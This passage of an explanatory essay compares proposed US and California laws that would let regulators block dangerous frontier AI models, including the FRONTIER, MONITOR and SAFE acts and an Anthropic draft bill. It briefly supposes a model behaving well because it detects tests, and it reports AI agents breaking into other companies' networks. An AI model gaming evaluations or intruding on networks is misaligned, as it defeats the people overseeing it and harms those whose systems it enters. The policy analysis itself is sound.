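In July, members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act, which would put the government's powers into law. Under the bill, independent organisations licensed by the government would assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could restrict a company's development work if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of assessment, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

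Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, set a similar test but made it harder to apply. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that the people evaluating models would need no licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording because it was not precise enough. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was.

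A test of imminence protects companies from officials who act on vague fears, and a court hearing protects them from officials with a grudge. But the imminence test makes the government wait to prove its case until the evidence is clear and little time is left to use it, which is the worst point in Collingridge's dilemma. If a model behaves well in tests because it can detect them, the evidence might never become clear. The imminence test works much better for a known danger, such as a model that has just helped somebody make a weapon, than for one that builds up inside a company over months.

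On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would require much earlier checks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, said that slowing down was not enough.

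The newest bills also move the decision earlier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House have drafted. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR comes closest to the Wingspread rule on the burden of proof because it would require approval before any advanced model is released. However, it would cover only the most advanced systems and would not necessarily require proof that they are harmless.

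MONITOR controls only the release of a model. SAFE would also control internal use by having government evaluators test a model before the company could use it. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. SAFE combines prior approval with liability, much as Shavell's reasoning suggests, but it would give a few officials a great deal of power over private research.

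None of these bills is law. SAFE has one Republican backer, and the others have none. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so around 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats.

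Even if SAFE passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The length of tasks AI can handle would grow about 32-fold in those 18 months at the pace METR reported in November.

California could act sooner. Wiblin describes recommendations from Newsom's government that would let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, place independent evaluators over every major AI company, and limit the computing power a company may devote to AI that does AI research. These are still only recommendations, and companies could challenge them in court. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, the dangers it addressed were mostly forecasts. He proposed these much stronger powers after AI agents had broken into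 other companies' networks and the leading companies had begun relying on AI to build their next models.
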